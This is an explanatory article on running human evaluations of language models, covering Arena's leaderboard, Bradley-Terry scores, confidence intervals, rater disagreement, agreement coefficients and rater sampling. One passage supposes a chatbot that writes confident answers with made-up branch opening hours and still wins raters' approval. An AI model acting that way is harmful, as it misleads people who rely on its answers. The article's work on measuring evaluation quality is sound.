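# Collecting diverse human judgments of language models and testing whether the results hold

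## What a human evaluation of a language model consists of

In a human evaluation of a language model, people read what the model wrote and judge it, and researchers use the judgments to draw a conclusion about the model, such as that it is more helpful than another. A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt; ChatGPT and Claude both run on one. People have to do the judging because many requests, such as one for a letter of condolence, have no answer key that a computer could check the response against. The people who judge are usually called *raters*, though some papers call them annotators, participants or voters. Each thing they judge is an *item*, which can be one response with its prompt, a pair of responses to the same prompt, or a whole conversation.

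These judgments now matter commercially, in large part because of one website, Arena. It began in 2023 as a UC Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply. The site shows the models' names after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count toward the ranking. On November 22, 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and was based on 9,241,799 votes.

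Arena is also a company that sells evaluations to model developers, including some whose models it ranks, and to other businesses. It released its first paid product in September 2025 (LMArena, 2026). By June 2026 its revenue was running at $100 million a year (Constantin, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, 2026). *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October 2026, up from $1.7 billion in January. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers can test several unreleased versions of a model under code names and get the results privately. Although the ranking has critics, developers already use strangers' votes to help decide which version of a model to release.

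### One small study in seven parts

Suppose a city library wants a chatbot for its help desk and has to choose between two models, A and B. (The case is invented, with numbers that keep the arithmetic easy.)

The library must first choose a *target population*, the people whose preferences the conclusion is about. It chooses adults who use the help desk. If it had chosen all adults in the city, including those who never ask a librarian anything, the other model might have been the right choice, and no amount of data from the desk would have shown that.

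The *sample of raters* is the people who judge the answers, here 25 visitors to the main branch on a Tuesday morning, many of them retired. Students who come in the evening may want shorter answers, so an evening sample could favor B if B writes shorter answers.

The *sample of items* is 50 questions from last month's log, each with a response from A and a response from B. During exam season, the log would have been full of homework questions. Arena's voters write the prompts themselves, which also skews the sample. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 135,634 Arena judgments from April to July 2025 and found that about 30 percent of the prompts concerned programming and software development, which few people ask about at a library desk.

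A human evaluation also includes the *question* that raters are asked, and its wording can change the result. Raters may choose one answer when asked which is more helpful and another when asked which they would trust. Even a question that looks foolproof can be ambiguous. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from earlier work in which the task is to say whether a picture contains a dog. The question leaves unclear whether the dog must be a real animal, whether it counts if only part of it is visible, and whether a wolf counts.

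The library's *answer format* is three buttons labeled A, B and tie. It could have asked for a score from 1 to 5 for each response instead. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose comparisons over scores in *Chatbot Arena* because they saw no way to hold a large crowd to one grading standard. They gave undecided voters two extra buttons, "tie" and "both are bad", but voters do not always use them. In the data that Jung and colleagues studied, more than 1,000 prompts were just greetings, to which the two replies often hardly differ, and voters still picked a winner 79 percent of the time. If the library dropped its tie button, people with no preference would have to pick a winner.

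Each question goes to five raters, which makes 250 judgments. Suppose nobody presses "tie". On 30 questions, three raters prefer A and two prefer B, and on the other 20, all five prefer B. The library needs a *rule for combining answers*. If it takes the majority on each question, A wins by 30 questions to 20. If it counts all the votes together, B wins by 160 to 90. Neither rule is wrong, but the first ignores the size of each majority, while the second gives a unanimous question more weight than a close one. The rule determines which chatbot the library buys, so the library should choose the rule before it sees the votes.

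The last part is the *conclusion*, "A is better than B" or the reverse. It leaves out the details of what the library has learned, which is that 25 Tuesday visitors, looking at 50 questions from one month, more often called one model's answers helpful under one way of counting.

### Keeping the judgments and measuring the doubt

Many datasets store only one answer per item and treat it as correct. This is the *gold label*, usually the majority verdict of a few raters. If the library kept gold labels alone, its file would list 30 wins for A and 20 for B, and the 60 votes for B on the questions that A won would be gone. *Disaggregated data* keep every rater's separate judgment, ideally with an identifier that stays the same from item to item, so that an analyst can later try the other rule or see whether the same few people always dissent. (Raters disagree for reasons that range from carelessness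 to real differences in values, and a gold label hides all of them equally.)

*N* is the number of items in a study and *K* is the number of judgments per item, so the library has N = 50 and K = 5. It could have collected the same 250 judgments with a *crossed design*, in which every rater judges every item, by having five visitors each judge all 50 questions. Since everyone would have seen the same questions, an analyst could tell whether a rater likes B in general or just saw questions that happen to suit B. However, the library would have heard from five people instead of 25. Its actual design is uncrossed, with 10 questions for each rater. Arena is an extreme case because a voter normally judges only replies to their own prompt, so K is 1 and nobody learns what a second person would have thought of the same pair.

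Suppose the library takes the majority judgment on each question and finds A ahead by 30 questions to 20. The *p-value* is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least this lopsided if the two models were equal. Fifty fair coin flips split 30 to 20 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 20 percent of the time, so the p-value is about 0.20. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Because the calculation assumes that the models are equal, a p-value of 0.20 does not mean there is a 20 percent chance that they are.

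*Statistical power* is the probability that a study will detect a difference that really exists. If model A would beat model B on 60 percent of all questions like those in the study, a study with 50 questions would reach significance only about 24 percent of the time. With 200 questions, the figure is close to 80 percent. A nonsignificant result from a small study is therefore only weak evidence that the models are equally good.

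A *confidence interval* gives a range instead of a yes or no. If model A wins on 30 of 50 questions, the 95 percent interval for its share of wins runs from about 46 to 74 percent. "95 percent" means that if the study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true share. The *bootstrap* is one way to calculate such an interval, using the collected data as a stand-in for the population. The analyst draws 50 questions at random from the original 50, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and then recalculates A's share. After 1,000 rounds, the analyst removes the lowest and highest 2.5 percent of the results, and the interval is the range of those that remain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same procedure for a log of votes between models.

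The interval depends on what the analyst redraws. Under the vote-counting rule, B has 64 percent. Redrawing the 250 votes one by one gives an interval of roughly 58 to 70 percent, while redrawing whole questions, each with its five votes, gives roughly 56 to 72 percent. The second interval is wider because votes on the same question tend to agree, so 250 of them carry less information than 250 unrelated votes would. Neither interval accounts for using a different set of raters, because the analyst would have to redraw the raters too.

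### From votes to scores

With two models a tally is enough. With 427 models, most of which have met only some of the others, researchers usually fit a *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each language model one score and predicts every vote from the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

If the two models have equal scores, the probability that A wins is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. The model is fitted by finding the scores that make the actual votes most probable. The version that Arena adopted in December 2023 counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. Before then, Arena used Elo ratings, the system from chess, which change after every game and give recent games more weight. That weighting suits chess because players improve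 and decline. Most language models don't change, and Arena has the full record of votes, so it can use all of them at once.

The raw scores are small numbers, and leaderboards stretch them onto a scale like the one in chess. Arena calls the step "purely cosmetic". As *ArtifactArena* (2026) writes it out, the displayed rating is 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × score. Putting that into the formula above, as *DSArena* (2026) does line by line, leaves

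P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is A's rating minus B's. A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a probability of 0.91. For a gap of 50 points, 50/400 is 0.125, 10 to the power of −0.125 is 0.75, and 1/1.75 is about 0.57. A model with a 50-point lead wins 57 votes in 100.

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) gives a different figure, 0.53, for the same 50 points because it uses e instead of 10 in the conversion formula. Arena's own code, as quoted in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), sets the base to 10, which supports 0.57.

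The top models in Arena's text ranking are closer in score than their ranks suggest. On November 22, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than the second-place model and 34 more than the fifteenth. With those leads, it would win about 51 of 100 votes against the second-place model and about 55 against the fifteenth.

Scores also come with confidence intervals. Chiang and colleagues compared two ways to compute them, the bootstrap and a formula called the sandwich estimator, which remains valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry model is only roughly true. They chose the formula because it gave narrower intervals in large samples. The code that LMArena later released also computes its intervals directly, without a bootstrap. Arena uses the intervals to work out a "rank spread", the best and worst place each model could hold. The spread can be wide. In a table of ten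 models from 2025 data in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, Grok 4 stood third with 1,093 points and an interval from 1,078 to 1,108. One model's interval lay entirely above that range and six others overlapped with it, so Grok 4's true place could have been anywhere from second to eighth.

### Four things "robust" can mean

Researchers often call a result robust, meaning that it stays the same when something else changes. The term means little unless they say what changed, which could be any of at least four things.

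One part of a human evaluation is its raters, and different raters might choose different models. If the raters are visitors to a library, for example, those who come in the evening might not choose the same model as those who come in the morning. Chiang and colleagues made a similar comparison on Arena and found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

Another part is the set of items, which can affect the size of a model's lead. Arena lets readers filter its ranking by type of prompt. On the same November day, Gemini 4 Carbon still ranked first when only software and IT prompts were included, but its lead was 1 point instead of 7 (Arena, 2026).

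Even when the raters and items stay the same, conditions such as the day, the screen layout and the order of the responses can change. Elangovan and colleagues cite an experiment in which 65 percent of users changed their rating when they saw the same item again after a short interval. Changing conditions also complicated a comparison on Arena in 2023, when the March release of GPT-4 scored 1,201 and the June release 1,152. With that gap, the March release would be expected to win about 57 of 100 votes against the June release. People may have preferred the older release, but Arena had retired it in June, so the voters may have changed since then, or its score may have benefited from not facing newer competitors. Arena put the older release back online, and its win rates held up after 1,000 new votes. This is evidence against the last two explanations, though 1,000 votes is not many.

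The fourth part is the analysis. The library's result is not robust to this choice, because the winner depends on whether the library counts questions or votes. Arena's ranking was more robust, as the order of the models stayed almost the same when Arena switched from Elo to Bradley-Terry.

A confidence interval describes only how results would vary across more samples drawn from the same source, by the same method, under the same conditions. It doesn't cover a change of source, such as a switch to raters recruited in the evening.

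### Robust and still wrong

A result could pass all four tests and still mislead, because the study measured something other than what the conclusion is about. Measuring the right thing is called *validity*. Suppose B writes smooth, confident answers but sometimes makes up a branch's opening hours. The raters, who have no timetable to check, find B more helpful. So do the evening visitors, and the result holds on new questions, a month later, and under either way of counting. Yet some people who rely on B's answers arrive to find the branch closed.

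Elangovan and colleagues think raters often mistake readable answers for correct ones. Psychologists have found that people tend to believe statements that are easy to read, and language models write very readable text. Yet nine of the 19 papers that Elangovan and colleagues sampled from leading medical journals used rating scales based on raters' impressions to assess whether answers were factually correct and complete. The researchers recommend splitting an answer into single facts and having raters check each one.

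Besides factual errors, preference ratings can miss how well people perform a task. In an older experiment, people chose between two menu designs for a sorting task and preferred the two-level menu, although they worked faster and made fewer mistakes with the one-level menu. Asking visitors "Which answer is more helpful?" collects only their opinions, so if the library cares whether they leave with what they came for, it will have to follow some of them and check.

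## Disagreement among raters and how it is measured

If the library keeps only gold labels, it loses the 60 votes for B on the questions that A won. Dropping those votes is an improvement if the people who cast them pressed the wrong button, but if they wanted a different kind of answer, the library loses some of the information it paid to collect.

### The argument for a gold label

The argument for majority voting assumes that every item has one right answer, that each rater is more likely to find it than to miss it, and that raters make mistakes independently of one another. If all three assumptions hold, a majority is more accurate than a single rater, and its accuracy increases as the group grows. If each rater is right 80 percent of the time, the majority answer is right about 90 percent of the time with three raters and about 94 percent with five. Because a few extra judgments improve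 accuracy this much, researchers commonly collect three to five per item, keep the majority answer and treat the dissenters as mistaken. Some save money by collecting fewer. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) describes a procedure in which all the raters first label the same data and then, once they agree well enough, each label a separate batch alone. Each item in these batches has only one rater (K = 1), so the labels can't show where raters would have disagreed.

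If 60 percent of a population finds a joke acceptable and 40 percent finds it offensive, a majority vote among three randomly drawn raters will return the minority's answer 35 percent of the time, even if everyone answers sincerely and carefully. (All three belong to the 40 percent with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, and exactly two do with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.288.) Using five raters lowers the figure only to 32 percent. A unanimous vote is also weak evidence that the population agrees, since three raters will all give the same answer about this joke 28 percent of the time.

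If 60 percent of a population finds a joke acceptable and 40 percent objects to it, the majority of a few hundred raters drawn from that population would almost always label it acceptable. Adding raters makes the label more stable by reducing sampling error, but it can't produce a single right answer where none exists.

Raters' errors are no longer independent when one cause misleads many raters at once. If confusing instructions lead everybody to the wrong answer on one item in ten, the majority can't be right more than 90 percent of the time, however many people vote. A shared lack of knowledge has the same effect. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. A rater with medical knowledge marks the claim true, while a rater without that knowledge marks it false each time.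 In a large group of raters without medical knowledge, nearly all would agree on the wrong answer.

### Forty raters for each conversation

Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, collected far more judgments per item than the usual three to five. For each of 990 conversations between people and a chatbot, they had 40 raters judge the last reply on 24 safety questions. The study used 96 raters in total, from two rating platforms, who lived in India and the United States. On about a quarter of the conversations, the raters split almost evenly, with 15 to 25 on each side. With only three or five raters, those conversations would often have looked settled, because three raters are unanimous a quarter of the time on an item that splits the population exactly in half.

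The team repeated the study four months later with another 96 raters, 19 of whom had taken part the first time. Eleven of the 19 contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Aroyo and colleagues call this concerning, but they report counts without rates, so the result for the eleven is hard to interpret. A rater who changed ten answers out of several thousand would be very consistent. The rater with 3,199 contradictions could have repeated at most 24,750 answers, since there were 990 conversations and 25 questions (24 on safety and one on whether the conversation made sense). This rater therefore changed at least about 13 percent of the repeated answers, though not necessarily through carelessness, because people can change their minds in four months.

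This line of work led to a public dataset, Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety (DICES), which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe in *DICES Dataset*. The conversations come from a collection in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply, though many of the results are harmless. In one that *SimBench* (2025) reprints, the user reports being fine, and the chatbot answers that the user doesn't have to talk to it. Raters had to decide whether this was unsafe for any reason, from violence to misinformation. They may differ on whether the reply is tactful or dismissive.

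DICES has two parts. In DICES-990, 173 raters from India and the United States each judged some of the 990 conversations, which gave 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. DICES-350 has a crossed design, in which 123 American raters each judged all 350 conversations on 16 questions. If a rater answered "yes, unsafe" to any question, the conversation counts as unsafe for that rater. DICES-350 also has a gold label for every conversation, which one in-house safety expert assigned and a pool of five others checked.

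Those gold labels allow a direct test of the majority argument. The expert label and the crowd's majority differed on 34 percent of the conversations. On 30 percent the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and on 4 percent the reverse was true. Independent mistakes can't explain a gap that large. If the experts were always right and each rater had only a 60 percent chance of matching them on any conversation, a majority of the 104 raters who passed the quality checks would match them about 98 percent of the time. Either most of the crowd missed things that experts know how to spot, or the crowd had a different idea of what "unsafe" means. The lopsided split fits both explanations, so the votes don't show which is correct.

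### Slips, ambiguity, instructions and views

Two people can judge the same item differently because one of them slipped, because the item is ambiguous, because the instructions are unclear or because they see the matter differently. Chew and colleagues borrow from survey research and psychological testing to separate some of these causes. When rater *i* judges item *j* on occasion *t*, they write the answer as

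answer = f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt)

where μ_j is the reading of the item that people share and δ_ij is the distance between that reading and this rater's own considered view. The difficulty of the item is β_j. The rater's standing habits, such as strictness, are ρ_i, and σ_ijt is a passing slip from tiredness or distraction. The function f turns all of this into the probability of each label. A gold label assumes that δ is zero for everybody.

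Different kinds of data isolate different sources of disagreement. Asking raters to judge the same item again helps to find slips, because they rarely slip twice on the same item but usually repeat a considered view. Raters also change their answers when an item is ambiguous, but then many of them do so on the same few items. Chew and colleagues quote the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", in which either the bird or the cage could be what talks. A crossed design, in which every rater judges every item, separates the effect of strict raters from that of difficult items.

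Instructions have no term of their own in the formula. Wording that confuses everyone looks like item difficulty, and wording that each rater quietly interprets in his or her own way looks like habit or opinion. The practical test is to change the wording. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, ran two paid pilot studies before asking raters to compare lines of dialogue. Participants found a five-point scale for style confusing, so the team cut it to three levels. They also struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, so the team asked for a plain yes or no. (Agreement after such a change needs some care, since fewer buttons also leave less room to disagree.)

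Even with good instructions and training, raters may disagree when the categories are harder to judge than, for example, whether a picture shows a cat. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, trained 24 linguistics students over a semester to sort sentences from TED talks by whether they expressed a feeling, judged somebody's behavior or appreciated a thing. The students still did not reach high agreement. None was a native English speaker, and the study had no untrained comparison group, so it is unclear how much the training helped.

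In the most informative design, raters explain their labels and later judge their own explanations. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave four raters 500 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Raters could give a pair more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, each rater saw all 1,933 labels and reasons without names, their own included, and marked whether each reason made sense. A label counted as an error if none of the raters who had given it still thought their own reason made sense.

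In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two raters answered "neither" because a lowest price doesn't determine the highest, and everyone later accepted that. One rater answered that the second sentence followed, but all four rejected the reason, including the person who wrote it. Another answered "contradiction" and later withdrew it, although two colleagues found the reason sound. A majority vote would have treated the last two labels alike, even though the raters judged the reasons for them differently.

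Over the whole set, raters upheld 88.6 percent of their own reasons, but 188 of the 500 items had at least one label that the raters who gave it no longer defended. After the raters withdrew these labels, the items still had an average of 1.5 different labels each, down from about 1.8. The team had picked items on which earlier raters had disagreed, so these rates of error and disagreement would be too high for ordinary data. A withdrawn label also isn't always a mistake, because the raters had by then read everyone else's reasons and may have been persuaded by some of them.

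Whether disagreement seems to come from the items or the raters can depend on how error is defined. Chew and colleagues reanalyzed the same data with two definitions. When they counted every departure from the consensus label as an error, error rates varied more across items than across raters (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the log-odds scale). When they counted only labels that a rater later rejected, the items hardly differed (0.05) and the raters differed a great deal (1.19). They conclude that much of the disagreement reflects stable differences between people, but there were only four raters, and some may simply have been stricter in the second round. In another of their models, whether a label was accepted depended very little on who had written it (0.13) and much more on who was judging it (1.08).

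Raters' explanations can reveal disagreement even when their labels match. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorted raters' reasons into categories and found that people who reasoned the same way nearly always chose the same label. Differences in reasoning were the larger source of variation. For example, two people might vote for chatbot A, one because they liked its brevity and the other because they liked its tone, and the labels alone would show perfect agreement.

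### Kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same answer. Its weakness is that people who answer at random will also agree sometimes, and often if one answer is much more common than the other. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

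The kappa formula calculates the agreement expected by chance from how often each rater uses each label. If one rater marks 70 percent of items safe and the other marks 60 percent safe, they would agree by chance on "safe" for 42 percent of items (0.7 × 0.6) and on "unsafe" for 12 percent (0.3 × 0.4), or 54 percent in total. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

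When nearly all items belong to one category, correcting for chance can make kappa very low even though the raters agree on most items. Suppose two raters both mark 90 of 100 conversations safe. Only the first rater marks five of the others unsafe, and only the second marks the remaining five unsafe. They agree on 90 percent of the conversations. But each of them marks 95 percent safe, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05. If each rater had marked half the conversations safe, the same 90 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.8.

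| Both say safe | Both say unsafe | Raters split | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |

Some people call the first result a paradox, but whether it misleads depends on the purpose of the study. The two raters never agreed that a conversation was unsafe, so −0.05 is a fair summary if the study is meant to find unsafe conversations. If it is meant to estimate what share of conversations is safe, kappa doesn't reflect how close the raters are, since both put that share at 95 percent. It's best to report the raw percentage and the count in each category alongside the coefficient.

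Kappa in this form takes two raters and one label per item. *Krippendorff's alpha* can handle any number of raters, including raters who skipped some items:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The observed part is the average disagreement between pairs of raters on the same item, and the expected part is the average disagreement if the labels were assigned to items at random. With alpha, the researcher can also decide how serious each disagreement is, so that 4 against 5 on a five-point scale counts for less than 1 against 5. Alpha is also about −0.05 in the skewed example, so switching coefficients does not avoid the problem.

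In DICES-350, alpha is only around 0.2. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) reports much higher values for other measures of agreement on the same data, and suggests that alpha may overcorrect for chance agreement because safe ratings outnumbered unsafe ones by two to one. That skew seems too mild to explain the result. Given the shares of safe, unsafe and unsure answers in the dataset, two raters would agree on a little under half of the conversations by chance. An alpha of 0.2 means that they actually agreed on roughly 59 percent, which is not much better. The other measures also use different scales. One is the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, which can never fall below half when there are two possible answers.

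There is no settled rule for what counts as a good agreement coefficient. Subasic and colleagues describe an average kappa of 0.33 as moderate, and other researchers use the same word for an alpha of 0.47. A rise in agreement isn't always an improvement. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) studies people who label events in videos while seeing an AI system's suggestions. If they agree more, the suggestions may have removed arbitrary differences over the exact second an event starts, or suppressed real differences over what the event was. The study therefore measures the two separately.

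For numerical scores, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation*, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or random error. An ordinary correlation can't replace it, because raters can have a correlation of 1 without ever giving the same score. This happens if one rater gives three answers 40, 60 and 80 points and another gives them 60, 80 and 100. The versions of the intraclass correlation that measure absolute agreement would be below 1 because of the 20-point gap.

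The intraclass correlation can describe a single rater or the average of several, and the two figures may be far apart. If *r* is the average correlation between two raters, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is approximately

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, asked nine people to score 300 chatbot answers from 0 to 100. The average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. For the average of all nine raters' scores, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of (9 × 0.967) / (1 + 8 × 0.967), or 0.996, which matches the intraclass correlation Tiwari reports.

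Those raters agreed so well that averaging their ratings could improve reliability only slightly. Averaging helps more when raters disagree. If the correlation between two raters averages only 0.2, the average of 104 raters still has a reliability of 0.96. Two people from such a pool would typically agree only weakly, but another 104 people from it would produce nearly the same averages. High reliability for the average is therefore no evidence that the raters share a view, and a paper that reports it should also report the reliability of a single rater.

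### Agreement within and between groups

A single agreement coefficient for a whole pool of raters can hide two groups that agree among themselves and disagree with each other. Prabhakaran and colleagues developed the GRASP framework to find such groups. For any group of raters, it measures how much members agree with one another, for example with Krippendorff's alpha, and how much they agree with everyone else, using a version of alpha that pairs each rater in the group with raters outside it. The *group association index* is the first number divided by the second. An index of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with each other. A higher value suggests a shared outlook, and a value below 1 means that members agree more with outsiders than with their own group.

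Looking at agreement inside and outside the group separately also helps. If both are high, the task is probably easy, and if both are low, people struggle to agree whatever group they belong to.

To check whether an index could be due to chance, the method repeatedly shuffles the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculates the index each time. Each rater keeps their own judgments but gets someone else's age, gender and ethnicity. If few of the shuffled datasets produce an index as extreme as the real one, chance is a poor explanation. Standard tests would be wrong here because they assume independent observations, and one rater's 350 judgments are not independent of each other.

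In DICES-350, neither age nor gender alone produced a significant result. Latine raters had an alpha of 0.215 among themselves and 0.189 with others, and the ratio of the two gives an index of 1.14. Combining ethnicity and gender gave more extreme values, with 1.26 for White men and 0.54 for Asian women. Prabhakaran and colleagues trace the White men's cohesion to a strong preference for "safe", which they chose nearly three times as often as "unsafe". However, each of these two groups had only nine raters, and after a correction for the number of tests, only the White men's index remained significant.

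A second dataset in the same paper has far more raters, with more than 4,300 people from eight world regions judging whether social media posts were offensive. The indexes for North America (1.31), sub-Saharan Africa (1.36) and Western Europe (1.22) all remained significant after the correction, but agreement within these regions was low, with alphas of about 0.14. Because the index is a ratio, it can be high even when both numbers are small and most members of the group disagree with each other. *Who and What?* (2026) attributes more of the variation to individuals' reactions to particular items than to raters' characteristics alone.

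### Leaving out the rater who disagrees

Researchers sometimes raise agreement by removing the rater who agrees least with the rest. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) did this in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, a study of language models that grade other models' answers. Six colleagues compared 120 pairs of answers to provide a human standard. One agreed with the other five at 0.49, while those five agreed among themselves at 0.56, so the team left that person out. The remaining five had an alpha of 0.47.

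Every group of six raters has one who agrees least with the others, and removing that person raises the average agreement by construction. Here the increase was small, from about 0.54 across all 15 pairs of raters to 0.56 without the sixth person. There is also no sign that the sixth person was careless. In 63 percent of the pairs that the remaining five judged differently, one rater called a tie and another chose one answer, and the study did not ask people why they chose a tie. The person removed may just have had a different idea of when two answers are equally good. If one in six people in the population has that idea, a panel of six will include one of them on average, and this rule will exclude that person.

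Casu and colleagues disclosed that they had excluded one of the six raters and checked whether this affected the results. On pairs where both the human and the automated judge picked a side, the same automated judge came first with five raters, with all six and with the five raters' majority label. The middle of the ranking changed, so the study's results for third and fourth place are less reliable than its result for first.

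DICES used a better rule for excluding raters. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters in DICES-350 for signs of poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. To judge speed, the team checked how often each rater took less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median time of 120 seconds per conversation. Speed is some evidence of attention, and it doesn't depend on which answers the rater gave. Identical labels are weaker evidence because a rater could sincerely find all 350 conversations safe, though this seems unlikely given that the team chose the set to include many unsafe ones.

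Several well-known statistical models estimate each rater's competence from how often they disagree with the answer the model infers to be correct, then give less weight to the less competent raters. These models will underestimate the competence of a careful rater from a minority that sees things differently. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) instead allows each group its own correct answer and counts only departures from that answer as possible carelessness.

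The test of NUTMEG used simulated data with 150 raters, 20 percent of them in a minority, and five labels for each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting and four older models got worse at recovering the minority's real opinion, while NUTMEG usually recovered it. Its estimates of raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, the most similar older model. The test favors NUTMEG, though, because the simulated raters behave exactly as the model assumes. Each one either gives the group's single answer or answers carelessly, and real groups are far less uniform. NUTMEG also requires users to specify in advance which groups matter.

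### Where automated judges match people

Disagreement among raters also limits how well an automated judge can appear to perform. Subasic and colleagues measured such disagreement with UPHELD, a dataset of conversations by professional scriptwriters. A language model wrote its own version of the next line, and five raters judged whether it matched the writer's line in content and style and whether it was a reasonable reply. All five agreed in only about a quarter of the cases.

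The team then asked automated judges to do the same and compared their answers with the most common human answer. A judge that answered yes or no scored 0.76 for matching that answer when only two of the five raters had agreed on it, 0.80 when three or four had, and 0.93 when all five had. A judge that used a five-point scale scored 0.34, 0.38 and 0.63 in the same cases.

Subasic and colleagues conclude that human disagreement is a good measure of how difficult an item is. That is partly right, but disagreement also makes the label a poor target. If only two of five raters gave an answer, five others might well have given a different one, so even a perfect judge couldn't match it reliably. The items with full agreement probably include many easy ones, since raters agreed most on the random replies and close paraphrases of the writer's line that were included as checks. Testing an automated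 judge only on items with unanimous human labels will therefore inflate its score.

A fairer benchmark for an automated judge is how well people agree with each other. Casu and colleagues measured how well each of their five raters agreed with the other four and got values from 0.30 to 0.41, after correcting for chance. The best automated judge scored 0.32, so it agreed with people about as well as some of them agreed with the rest.

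An automated judge may disagree with human raters even when the raters agree with one another. The nine people in Tiwari's study agreed almost perfectly, but the scores of two small automated judges had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with theirs. Both judges were very consistent, giving an answer the same score all three times in 97 and 92 percent of cases. Repeating a judgment can reveal occasional errors, but not errors that the judge makes every time.

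### When one answer is enough

Gold labels are still appropriate for questions that have a right answer, such as whether a picture shows the digit 7 or whether a branch closes at six. Preserving a wrong answer to such a question as a perspective would only add errors to the data. Chew and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume a single shared truth for recognizing objects and digits, and more generally where disagreement comes mainly from difficult items rather than stable differences between people. In such cases they recommend spending the money on clarifying the items and improving the instructions. The best three automated judges in the study by Casu and colleagues were also more consistent on questions with right answers, repeating their own verdicts 98 or 99 percent of the time on mathematics and science and somewhat less often on open-ended prompts.

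However, a factual question justifies using a gold label but not choosing that label by majority vote. If most raters have never seen the library's timetable, their majority answer is unreliable, and one person who looks up the closing time is more reliable than all of them. The same applies to a rule that somebody has the authority to set. If a company decides that its chatbot must never recommend a dose of medicine, an expert who knows the rule can label replies correctly even if most of the public would find them harmless. This may be part of what happened in DICES, where the experts who assigned the gold labels also wrote the guidelines for raters.

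Many evaluations combine questions that have a gold label with questions that don't. For example, "Is this answer good?" covers both whether the closing time is correct and whether the tone is friendly. The library could ask about these separately, check the judgments of the closing time against its timetable, and keep every vote on tone.

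## Recruiting raters and weighting their answers

If the library keeps every vote on tone, the outcome depends on who votes. Its target population is adults who use the help desk, but so far it has heard from 25 people who happened to come in on a Tuesday morning. Most researchers would advise it to find a more diverse or more representative sample. "Diverse" and "representative" can describe quite different samples, though, and the library can't afford to recruit them all.

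### What "diverse" can mean

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, reviewed what researchers mean when they call a sample representative. One meaning is a *miniature*, in which every group has the same share of the sample as of the population. Another is *coverage*, in which every relevant kind of person appears, whatever the proportions. Among 108 papers that presented new datasets at a machine learning conference in 2021, 61 percent appealed to coverage and 14 percent to a miniature. Ten papers claimed that their data were representative without giving a reason. Researchers who want to compare groups often recruit equal numbers from each group instead.

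Suppose the library can pay for 200 raters. Ninety percent of desk users grew up speaking the local language and 10 percent learned it later. The table shows the margin of error, in percentage points, for the share of people who prefer model A if opinion is about evenly split. (With equal numbers, the library has to reweight the two groups to their real shares before it can estimate a figure for all users.)

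| Sample | Native speakers | Later learners | Margin for all users | Margin for later learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same proportions as the population | 180 | 20 | ±7 | ±22 |
| Equal numbers | 100 | 100 | ±9 | ±10 |

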